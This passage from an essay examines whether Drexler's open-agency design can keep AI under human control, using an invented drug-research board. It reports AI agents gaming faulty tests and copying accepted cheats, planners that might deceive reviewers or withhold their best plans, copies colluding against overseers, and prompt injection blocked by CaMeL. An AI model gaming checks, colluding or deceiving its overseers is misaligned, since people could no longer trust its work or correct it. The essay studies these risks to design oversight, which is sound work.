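Presentation affects that decision, even when both sides get to speak. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most versions, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a strong first impression, while both sides kept to the facts of the story. This moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so unselected rewrites would probably have less effect. But training a planner on people's verdicts would also favour the most effective rewrites, so the selection is realistic in that respect.

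AI is already very good at persuasion without an opponent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the political issues, prepared in advance and competed for bonuses. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

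AI's advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and people could barely tell whether the claims were true. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

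A drug board is in a somewhat different position from the people in these experiments, who were volunteers discussing British politics with a stranger. The board has expertise, time and other advisers. AI's advantage was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, but it didn't disappear. Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later, but a board could already have signed off on a plan by then.

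These results give the board a reason to limit how much and how fast its advisers write, much as Kenton and colleagues limited their critics. If each side submitted a two-page case and the board had time to check the claims before voting, the AI would lose some of its advantage. But such short cases would leave out details that might matter, and some good plans may be impossible to explain in two pages.

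### Work with no answer key

Most evidence in favour of critics comes from programs, puzzles and mathematics, where researchers knew the right answers and could measure who was fooled. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks crisp and distinguish them from fuzzy tasks, where experts may disagree about what a good result is. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. In others, human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon the idea.

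In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading systems produced. This is mildly reassuring, because the experts could still tell that the work was poor. But it doesn't test Drexler's case, in which the planner is better than its reviewers. Developers also find it easier to train AI on work they can score, so AI may surpass people last at the tasks people are worst at judging.

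In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only check whether a number went up. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes predictions that come true. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to judge the work by thinking it through, and their record is much weaker. The fibrosis programme is mainly normal science. If the board approves a bad compound, the animal tests or the trial of 60 volunteers will probably expose the mistake before the drug reaches the public, though not without harm. Reviewers therefore don't have to catch every mistake in a plan that includes tests like these.

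That protection is missing when the first serious failure can't be undone. Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about AI that assesses whether its own successor is safe, because people might deploy a dangerous system before discovering that the assessment was wrong. A plan to run infrastructure for decades would raise the same problem. Carlsmith hopes that AI can first do a lot of safety research that experiments or formal methods can check, and that people can use the results to get better at judging research that can't be checked this way. He is unsure how far AI assistance can extend human judgement, and finds it hard to imagine ordinary online workers evaluating new work in string theory, even with AI help.

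### Judging the output or trusting the source

Carlsmith says people can evaluate work by examining the output, which here is the plan, or the process that produced it, including how developers trained the AI and how it behaves elsewhere. Most real evaluation mixes the two. A hospital has reason to trust its laboratory, so it doesn't repeat every test the laboratory runs. In describing its research priorities, Anthropic likewise says it wants to know whether a model's outputs look harmless and whether the model reached them "for the right reason". The commenter on Drexler's post wanted something close to this.

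Drexler's design relies on examining outputs so that nobody has to trust the planner. Evidence from debate suggests this works well where a critic can point to a flaw that people can confirm. Where that isn't possible, the board would also need evidence about the planner. It could study how the system performs on problems with known answers and whether it behaves the same way on other problems. Carlsmith thinks this could be very informative even if nobody can interpret the network, as long as the system isn't manipulating the evidence. Reading the system's reasoning would also help, but the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

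A planner that secretly works against its users would make both kinds of evaluation less reliable. It might recognise the problems with known answers and behave well on them, and its errors would appear where they did the most harm instead of at random. Reviewers would then have to guard against the worst plan it could get past them, which is harder than coping with honest mistakes. It could also withhold its best ideas. Critics can examine only the plans they receive, so the fibrosis board might approve the best of 1,000 safe but mediocre plans and never learn that the planner could have produced a much better one.

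## What the limits cost in capability

If limits on AI cost too much, developers won't use them. There are two ways to measure this capability tax. One gives a limited and an unlimited design the same budget and compares what they achieve. The other requires the same result from both and compares what they spend:

Performance tax = 1 − (limited design's result ÷ best unlimited design's result), at equal cost

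Cost tax = (limited design's cost ÷ best unlimited design's cost) − 1, at equal performance

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a unified agent with $3 million finds 20 good compounds for the fibrosis programme. An open agency finds 18 with the same money and would need $3.9 million to find 20. The performance tax is 10% and the cost tax is 30%. The two can differ much more. If the open agency could never find more than 18, however much it spent, the performance tax would still be 10% but the cost tax would be infinite.

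The tax can't be negative, because the best unlimited design can divide its work among several systems whenever that helps. If a team of AI systems beats a single agent in an experiment, dividing the work may not reduce capability on that task, but the limits haven't made AI more capable than it could be without them.

Limits reduce performance in several ways. Systems that split a job lose any information they don't pass to one another, and work stops while people decide whether to approve a plan. Restrictions can keep a system from information or tools that would have helped it. A system that starts afresh on every task can't build on what it learned from the last one. Most experiments measure only the performance loss from splitting the work, not the total loss.

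### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a job has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and a system gets each step right 99.9% of the time. It completes the job with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

Now suppose three systems attempt each step independently and the majority answer is used. A step goes wrong only if at least two are wrong, which happens about three times in a million (3 × 0.001²). The whole job then succeeds about 99.7% of the time but takes three times as much computation.

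The systems have to vote after each step. If three systems each did the whole job and then compared results, at least two would be right only about 31% of the time, which is worse than using one system. Dividing the job into small tasks makes the extra attempts worthwhile.

The gain also depends on the three systems making different mistakes. If they make some of their errors together, it shrinks quickly:

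| Share of errors that all three systems make together | Chance that all 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| 1% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 61% |
| All | 37% |

Majority voting lowers accuracy on steps that a system usually gets wrong. If three independent attempts are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

### A million steps without an error

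In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied this arithmetic to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier research had found that leading language models could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

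Meyerson and colleagues made every move a separate task. In each call, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned one move and the resulting position. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system solved the puzzle without error.

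If p is the chance that one answer is right, k is the required lead and s is the number of steps, then

P(every step is right) = [1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k]^(−s),

assuming independent errors and only one plausible wrong answer at each step. With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes would solve the puzzle about 35% of the time, and a lead of three about 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a job twice as long costs little more than twice as much. However, the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps that each call handles, because long sequences of moves rarely match exactly.

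The errors were independent enough for voting to work. In a trial on 10,000 steps, two separate runs never failed on the same step. But in the full experiment, one step took 18 rounds to settle. If the system had accepted long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes would both have been wrong on far more steps than independent errors would explain.

This experiment doesn't measure the capability tax. A short conventional program solves the puzzle perfectly, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, and an unlimited agent could write that program for almost nothing. They left out models with tools to test whether language models could carry out a long plan. The cost tax here would be very large compared with the best unlimited design.

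The result weakens the objection that a system made of very many small tasks must eventually fail because mistakes accumulate. It also supports part of the safety case, because a small model was good enough and each call was given only one step, so people could restrict and audit it closely.

But the prompt supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with a plan) from execution, and they tested execution. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, they also had models divide the problem themselves, with promising results. Many steps in the fibrosis programme, such as calculating a dose or checking a stock order, are like a disk move. Working out why the rats' livers failed is different, because nobody knows the steps in advance and two good explanations won't match word for word.

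### When a team does worse than one agent

Most work needs more judgement than moving disks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and every design had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. In the first of four team designs, agents worked separately and a program only joined their results together. In the second, agents debated as equals. The third put workers under an orchestrator, and the fourth also let those workers message each other directly.

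The orchestrated team is closest to an open agency. The last column compares it with the best of the five designs, including the single agent, on each kind of task.

| Kind of task | One agent | Orchestrated team | Best of the five designs | Performance tax on the orchestrated team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 0% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 52.2% | 3% |
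| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% | 6% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% | 8% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% | 21% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 56.8% | 50% |

The structure of the task explains the extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third studied operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, put the materials in place and made the object. A team instead gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although any of them could have checked both immediately. The team used up its budget on messages, and each step still had to wait for the one before.

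Kim and colleagues estimate that teams also needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance, with the orchestrated team needing about 3.9 times as many. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of AI teams that build applications, found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as more joined.

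Teams also tended to help less as the models improved. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding agents usually reduced performance. This is a rule of thumb, because the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in cases that weren't used to fit it. The software and command-line results also come from only 20 tasks for each combination of model and design. If the rule holds, better models will pass 45% on more and more tasks, and dividing those tasks among agents, as open agency does, will usually reduce performance.

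Drexler doesn't divide the work mainly to improve performance, so a team that does slightly worse may still be worth using. An independent check would easily justify a 3% loss on software repair. A 50% loss on a three-step job in Minecraft would be hard to accept, but nobody has to divide that job. People could give all of it to one system as a single bounded task, and divide work at points where one system can finish before the next begins. The fibrosis programme's five handovers follow that pattern.

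The experiment doesn't measure all the effects of the limits on capability. No person approved anything, and the systems had no separate budgets or permissions. The experiment also leaves out the computing power that critics in an open agency would use to examine plans the board then rejected.

### Plans that incoming text can't change

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, limits what an AI system can do with the text it reads. It protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a supplier's price list for the compound-finder to email its results to a stranger. An ordinary agent might obey, because the price list and its real instructions both reach it as text.

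In CaMeL, one model writes the plan as a short program, based on the user's request and without seeing any outside text. A second model reads the supplier's price list but can't use any tools. It can only supply values the plan requires, such as the price of a solvent, so the supplier could give a false price but couldn't add a step to the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system labels every value with its origin and checks the rules before each action. An attacker can normally trick a system that has permission to send email into sending private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because it tracks where the data came from.

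*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) tested CaMeL mainly on AgentDojo, a collection of everyday computer tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, or about 8% fewer. Some loss is unavoidable when the plan comes first. If a chemist writes "do whatever the laboratory's email asks", nobody can plan the work without reading the email, and letting the email determine the plan removes the protection.

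*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the idea to several agents, since a hidden instruction in a database can pass from the agent that reads it to others. It describes the original design as losing comparatively little capability and being much more secure than three simpler defences. This is probably the most useful evidence so far on how much capability an open agency would lose, because CaMeL has an external plan and separate roles. But its tasks are short. A four-year drug programme would need new plans whenever an experiment gave a surprising result, and every new plan would depend on what the systems had read.

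### Projects that take a person weeks

AI can now work alone on much longer jobs, so stopping for approval is a bigger disadvantage than before. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models complete tasks at their horizon about half the time, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had earlier estimated a doubling time of 196 days (about 6.4 months) for 2019 to 2025.

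A simple calculation suggests that checking an agent's work in stages can make a long project feasible. Suppose a project would take a person 270 hours, and every hour's worth of work carries the same risk of failure. An agent with a 27-hour horizon, meaning it succeeds at half of 27-hour tasks, would complete the whole project without checks with probability 0.5^10, or about one time in 1,000. If people divide the project into ten equal stages and check each one reliably, the agent needs two attempts per stage on average, so it finishes after about 20 stages' worth of work.

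If horizons keep doubling at this rate, they will reach 270 hours in about a year. An agent could then complete the project in one go half the time, so it would need two attempts on average, which is again 20 stages' worth of work. Checking each stage would reduce that to about 11. The checks would still save computing, but the project would be possible without them, and some companies would skip them to save the reviewers' time.

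The measurements are less exact than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The true value of the 27-hour figure could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress.

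Work inside companies is also messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task-length estimates based on METR's method with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Models are weaker at judgement too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

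The limits will reduce capability more on some tasks than on others. Models are best at working alone on tasks with checkable answers, and a program can often check those answers, so the work needn't wait for people. Where success depends on judgement, people are slower but still have more to contribute. The loss of capability would be hardest to avoid if AI surpassed people at judgement while its work remained difficult to check.

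Long horizons are also weak evidence of how much a system loses by starting afresh on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer, who knows little about the project. An experienced colleague might need much less time. An AI system that keeps nothing between tasks starts each one as a new employee would. If it needs two days to learn the fibrosis laboratory's machines and a task lasts ten days, it spends a fifth of each task relearning them (these numbers are invented).

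Drexler's 2019 report offers a way to recover much of this. Developers would collect experience from many uses of a system, build it into the next version, and keep designs in a shared library for later jobs. In the laboratory, the system could end each task by writing notes for its successor, which people could read before passing them on. The notes would preserve what can be written down. Developers would still have to decide which experience was safe to train on. The experiments with divided systems don't measure how much performance would remain.

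### Tactics and strategy

Critics have worried most about the delay from waiting for human approval, because Gwern and others expect competition to push people out of decisions. Drexler replies that this pressure is strong for tactical decisions but weak for strategic ones. He expects AI to control missile guidance and financial trading directly, because they need decisions faster than people can make them. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, are less urgent and often have no clear measure of success. "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options", Drexler writes, so people can benefit from AI's judgement without handing over the choice.

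His example of a slow decision that authorises fast action is American nuclear strategy, which officials have planned and revised over decades and which provides for an immediate counterstrike. The fibrosis board could likewise approve a rule in advance that stops an animal test as soon as a certain enzyme rises too far, so nobody has to wait for a meeting.

Drexler expects that surprises will rarely demand a new strategy faster than people can choose one. Even then, a leader could choose quickly from a list of good options, or an earlier plan could allow for unusual flexibility. He also thinks leaders will want to keep their authority, because handing over increasingly important decisions would bring more risk and less benefit unless people were very confident that AI would choose as they would.

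This is a good answer to the claim that competition must eventually remove people from every decision, at least for slow work such as the fibrosis programme. Oversight can also improve the result because, as Drexler points out, finding out what people want is part of designing something for them. The time spent on it isn't simply lost.

His argument is weaker when many quick decisions add up to a strategy. Suppose the compound-finder places 10,000 small orders, each within its permissions, and three-quarters of them concern one family of molecules. By the time the board meets to choose a direction, the laboratory has staff, stocks and data only for that family. The board can still formally choose another direction, but changing has become expensive. The board could prevent this by capping the share of the budget that goes to any one approach before a review, but this would interrupt the work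 more often.

A quick choice from a list also gives people little control if a persuasive AI system wrote the list and decided what to leave out. If AI became clearly better than people at choosing among the options, every human choice that differed from the AI's would tend to reduce performance, even if people had unlimited time to decide. Drexler would answer that people should still decide what they want. That is persuasive for a trade-off between a patient's lifespan and comfort, but less so for a choice between two mouse tests.

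### A few models in many roles

Since Drexler's 2019 report, the market has mostly produced a few general models that do very different jobs on request, rather than separate specialists. Kim and colleagues used the same nine models for financial analysis, office tasks and Minecraft. The million-step experiment used the same model for every agent and varied only the details of the step. On this point, Ngo's expectation of general systems has held up better than Drexler's picture.

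Meyerson and colleagues note that companies increasingly give narrow subtasks to small language models, which can be cheaper and more reliable. When they compared models themselves, a small one cost less per correct step than more advanced reasoning models. A company might therefore use a strong general model to plan and cheap ones to carry out most of the work.

General models don't need open-ended goals, and much of their commercial use is still through services that answer one request at a time. A personal agent with standing access to someone's accounts is different because it can act without waiting for a request.

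People can still limit such an agent's authority, for instance by letting it buy groceries but not change jobs for them. Everyday errands are tactical in Drexler's sense, and a spending limit or a list of approved shops would inconvenience the user very little. A harder problem for his proposal is that users may drop such limits once approving each exception becomes a nuisance. A company that removes the approval step can offer a more convenient product immediately, while the harm from removing it may be rare and fall partly on other people.

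## Does control of the parts survive at transformative scale?

The fibrosis board can read all five of its handovers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a health ministry runs drug research through AI services that complete a million handovers a day, and that its staff can examine 200 of them, chosen at random. If a fault is common enough to affect 1% of handovers, the staff have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of examining at least one bad handover. But if only one handover that day is bad, and it would release a dangerous microbe, the chance that they examine it is one in 5,000.

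AI monitors could read the rest, but the ministry would then depend on how the monitors behave as a group. It would also need to track the overall direction of the services, because a million handovers can each be sound and still add up to a harmful trend.

### Tendencies without a will

In a simple model, one of Drexler's tropisms, or tendencies without a will, could arise in a market for AI services. Suppose a few compound-finding services return their results in a format that only their own follow-up tools read well, and the ratio of these services to the others grows by 10% each time contracts come up for renewal. If they start with 1% of the market, they will have half of it after 48 renewals, which takes 12 years with quarterly contracts and less than a year with weekly ones. Customers then find it hard to leave, even though every task ended on time and no service planned the result.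 Shorter tasks speed this up because each renewal is another round of selection.

An agent that wanted to keep its customers could offer an open format for years, then close it once everyone depended on it. A tropism only follows what is profitable now, so a rule requiring open formats would stop this one until some other kind of dependence happened to spread. Ordinary regulation should therefore work better against tropisms than against a scheming agent.

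However, Drexler's report says that the same subgoals also arise as intended services. Companies buy security, legal defence and advice on keeping customers. A planner with the bounded task of proposing ways to keep customers next year looks ahead, so ordering such a plan can give the whole system foresight.

Drexler also argues that a system made of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent. Suppose three advisers rank plans A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each adviser is consistent, but no set of scores for the plans could produce these results, so the group isn't maximising anything.

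This refutes the claim that a collection of services must amount to a single maximiser. It doesn't make the collection safe, because whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. A wins if it faces the winner of B against C, and C wins if it faces the winner of A against B. In an open agency, the orchestrator might set that order. If it had a persistent aim, it could then steer the group towards that aim, even though the group has no aim of its own.

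### Quarterly tasks and a share price

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo worries that firms will remove people who no longer improve decisions, and then set a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". A firm could do this without merging its services into one agent. Every quarter, it could give a planner a budget of up to $50 million and a new task of making the share price as high as possible on the quarter's last day. Each task would have a result, a budget and a deadline, but the series would never end if a timer started the next task automatically.

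The deadline also does less than it seems to. In a standard model, a share is worth all the profits investors expect, with later profits discounted:

Price = Σ profitₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ.

If profits grow by 3% a year and investors discount them by 8%, profits more than ten years away account for (1.03 / 1.08)^10, or about 62%, of a firm's share price. A planner with three months to raise that price therefore has a reason to secure the firm's income for decades, perhaps by buying out competitors or weakening a regulator. The foresight here comes from investors, who judge only what the firm will earn. In MONA training, it also comes from outside the system, but from a person who judges whether each step looks acceptable.

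It would help if the firm instead scored the planner on the number of patients treated within budget that quarter, though the planner might then neglect research. People could also decide each quarter whether to set another task, but competition would push them to automate that decision. Ngo objects that the notion of a "service" is fuzzy and may not make sense for much more powerful AI. The quarterly planner shows the problem, since each run is a service but the series of runs is close to being an agent.

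### What makes collusion hard

Giving AI systems separate roles protects people only if the systems don't collude against the people in charge. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler assumes that each system might be deceptive and asks what would make collusion a losing strategy. The table lists his conditions. The last column assesses a common arrangement today, in which many copies of one general model work on a long project.

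| Condition | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Many copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Few actors | Many actors | Many copies, but only one model |
| Defectors | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Depends on whether one objection stops the work |
| Diversity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Same training, with different instructions |
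| Communication | Any pair can exchange information | Few, limited channels | Often a shared record or code repository |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, little visibility | Many rounds of visible work |
| Shared knowledge | All the actors know these circumstances | They lack such knowledge | Broad training, so hard to keep from them |

Using more critics helps catch a bad plan only if the critics are different. Suppose each critic has a 90% chance of keeping quiet about a bad plan. If 50 critics decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is about 0.5%. If they all make the same decision half the time because they are copies, and decide independently the other half, that chance rises to about 45%. Adding another thousand copies would hardly change it.

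Elementary game theory explains why repetition matters. Say that two systems each gain 3 points a round by covering for each other. A system that exposes its partner gets 5 points once, and then both get 1 point a round. In a single round, exposing the partner pays better. If the chance of another round is δ, covering pays at least as well when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ),

which means when δ is at least 0.5. Designers can keep δ low by restarting systems from the same saved state and changing which ones work together, so that no system can reward or punish another for what it did earlier. Drexler thinks designers would choose such arrangements anyway, since diverse critics catch more errors and fixed models give stable results.

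That was more plausible for the systems Drexler had in mind in 2019, which answered separate questions. An agent that works on one project for weeks needs a memory, and a team does better if its members can read each other's work. Companies therefore have reasons to create several of the conditions Drexler wants to avoid. They could still use a different company's model as the critic, which would cost little and add more diversity than new instructions would. The present arrangement gives less protection against collusion between copies than Drexler's design would, though this doesn't show that copies do collude.

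### Cheating that spreads through a team

The best experiments on how behaviour passes between agents study something simpler than collusion. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models, and set the design and predictions of each before running it. The experiments included 20,111 agents, but this total counts every model session that submitted work, so an agent that worked for three rounds counts three times.

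Agents received programming problems from *ImpossibleBench*, in which one test requires a wrong answer. Their instructions were not to treat test inputs as special cases, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could also open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most versions, a program had labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

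Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, while 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a statement that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents given that statement cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such statement cheated in 4 of 68.

Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats:

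| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. So cheating doesn't inevitably spread through teams of AI agents. However, Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

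Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of the other agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Some of this gap may arise because a problem that is easy to cheat on would produce both more cheats and more cheating neighbours. Some agents also cheated before any neighbour had, so the planted cheater wasn't the only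 source. The experiments that changed only the record are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

### Imitation is not a shared aim

Agents probably copied for two reasons. The record gave them working code for a test they couldn't pass without cheating, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. They also seem to have taken the label "accepted" as permission, since they copied the same code much more often when it had that label.

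Neither explanation involves a common goal. Each agent worked on its own copy of the problem, and its cheating didn't help its teammates. When the cheater recommended the trick in the team chat, the other agents cheated no more than before. Evidence of a common goal might include an agent giving up some of its own score to protect another's cheat, or several agents carrying out separate parts of a plan that made no sense for any of them alone. Vaid's experiments weren't designed to test for this.

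The cheating also depended on what the agents could see. In one experiment, agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. These results support Drexler's advice to restart systems between tasks, and suggest that a system can leave notes for its successor without passing on everything it picked up.

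Still, imitation can defeat oversight even when the services share no aim. If an automatic check accepts the dark dye that passes the fibrosis assay by absorbing light, and other services read about the result and copy it, the board may soon have 40 compounds from 40 services that look like independent successes but reflect the same error. Rival proposals and critics are supposed to prevent such shared errors.

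The experiments also bear on Drexler's hope that a single honest critic can disrupt a deception. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent warned the team that the test was faulty. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already accepted it. A single objection is therefore much more useful before a result is approved, or if it automatically stops the work. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests, which resembles the laboratory's secret second assay.

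Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The first 14 experiments, including those with networks, used GPT-5.6 Luna, which copied more readily than the other models in the table. We don't yet know how often such cheating starts and spreads in companies' own teams of agents.

### AI research with people outside the loop

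Automated AI research is a harder case than drug research. It mostly happens on computers, so animal and human trials don't slow it down, and it produces the next generation of the systems that do the work.

Drexler argues that human oversight need not slow this research, because people can guide and monitor it without participating in the central research loop. For example, people could choose an objective in the evening, let AI services test 5,000 changes to a training method overnight, and study the results in the morning. The services would not have to wait for approval between tests. Drexler also distinguishes basic research, such as the search for a better learning algorithm, from applications that act in the world, which he thinks raise different concerns.

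That separation is weaker when the basic research produces the next planner or critic. If the change that scores best overnight also makes models more likely to game their tasks, the morning report will show only the better score. People outside the loop can guide it well if they measure the right things and can stop the loop before the new model starts judging other models.

Evidence about how far this automation has gone comes mainly from companies' internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts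 for about 80% of the present acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate of the speed-up is rough. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a more pessimistic conclusion than METR. He writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds its own successors, perhaps less than a year away.

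A month earlier, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. It reported that people remained involved, although AI was taking over some components. Decrypt's news story on the findings, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

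These findings are compatible. They concern different companies, and METR measured how fast models improve, while the 88% figure measures how often people take part. A company's models could improve twice as fast while a person is still involved in most changes. The 88% figure is also little evidence of how closely anyone looks at each change. Suppose an engineer used to handle five changes in an eight-hour day, or 96 minutes each. If AI drafts let the same engineer handle 50, a person would still steer the same share of changes, but each would get less than ten minutes, a tenth of the time it got before.

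DeepMind's position also seems to be shifting. In late November, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. According to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026), agents there now control part of the computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. People can still see the agents' reasoning, and Kavukcuoglu says that full self-improvement remains far away.

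If this account is right, some of DeepMind's researchers have moved from participation to guidance and monitoring, much as Drexler proposed. The agents allocate a budget, but the lab can still decide how large it is. DeepMind hasn't said what share of its computing the agents control. The share matters because an agent with 2% of the machines can waste them, but agents with 60% would largely decide what the next model was like.

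Faster research also leaves less time for the people outside the loop. A six-week safety review takes up about 12% of a year. If AI makes a year's progress in six months, the same review takes up 23% of the time, so there is more pressure to shorten it. Warning signs may also become visible late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

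### Rivals who accept no limits

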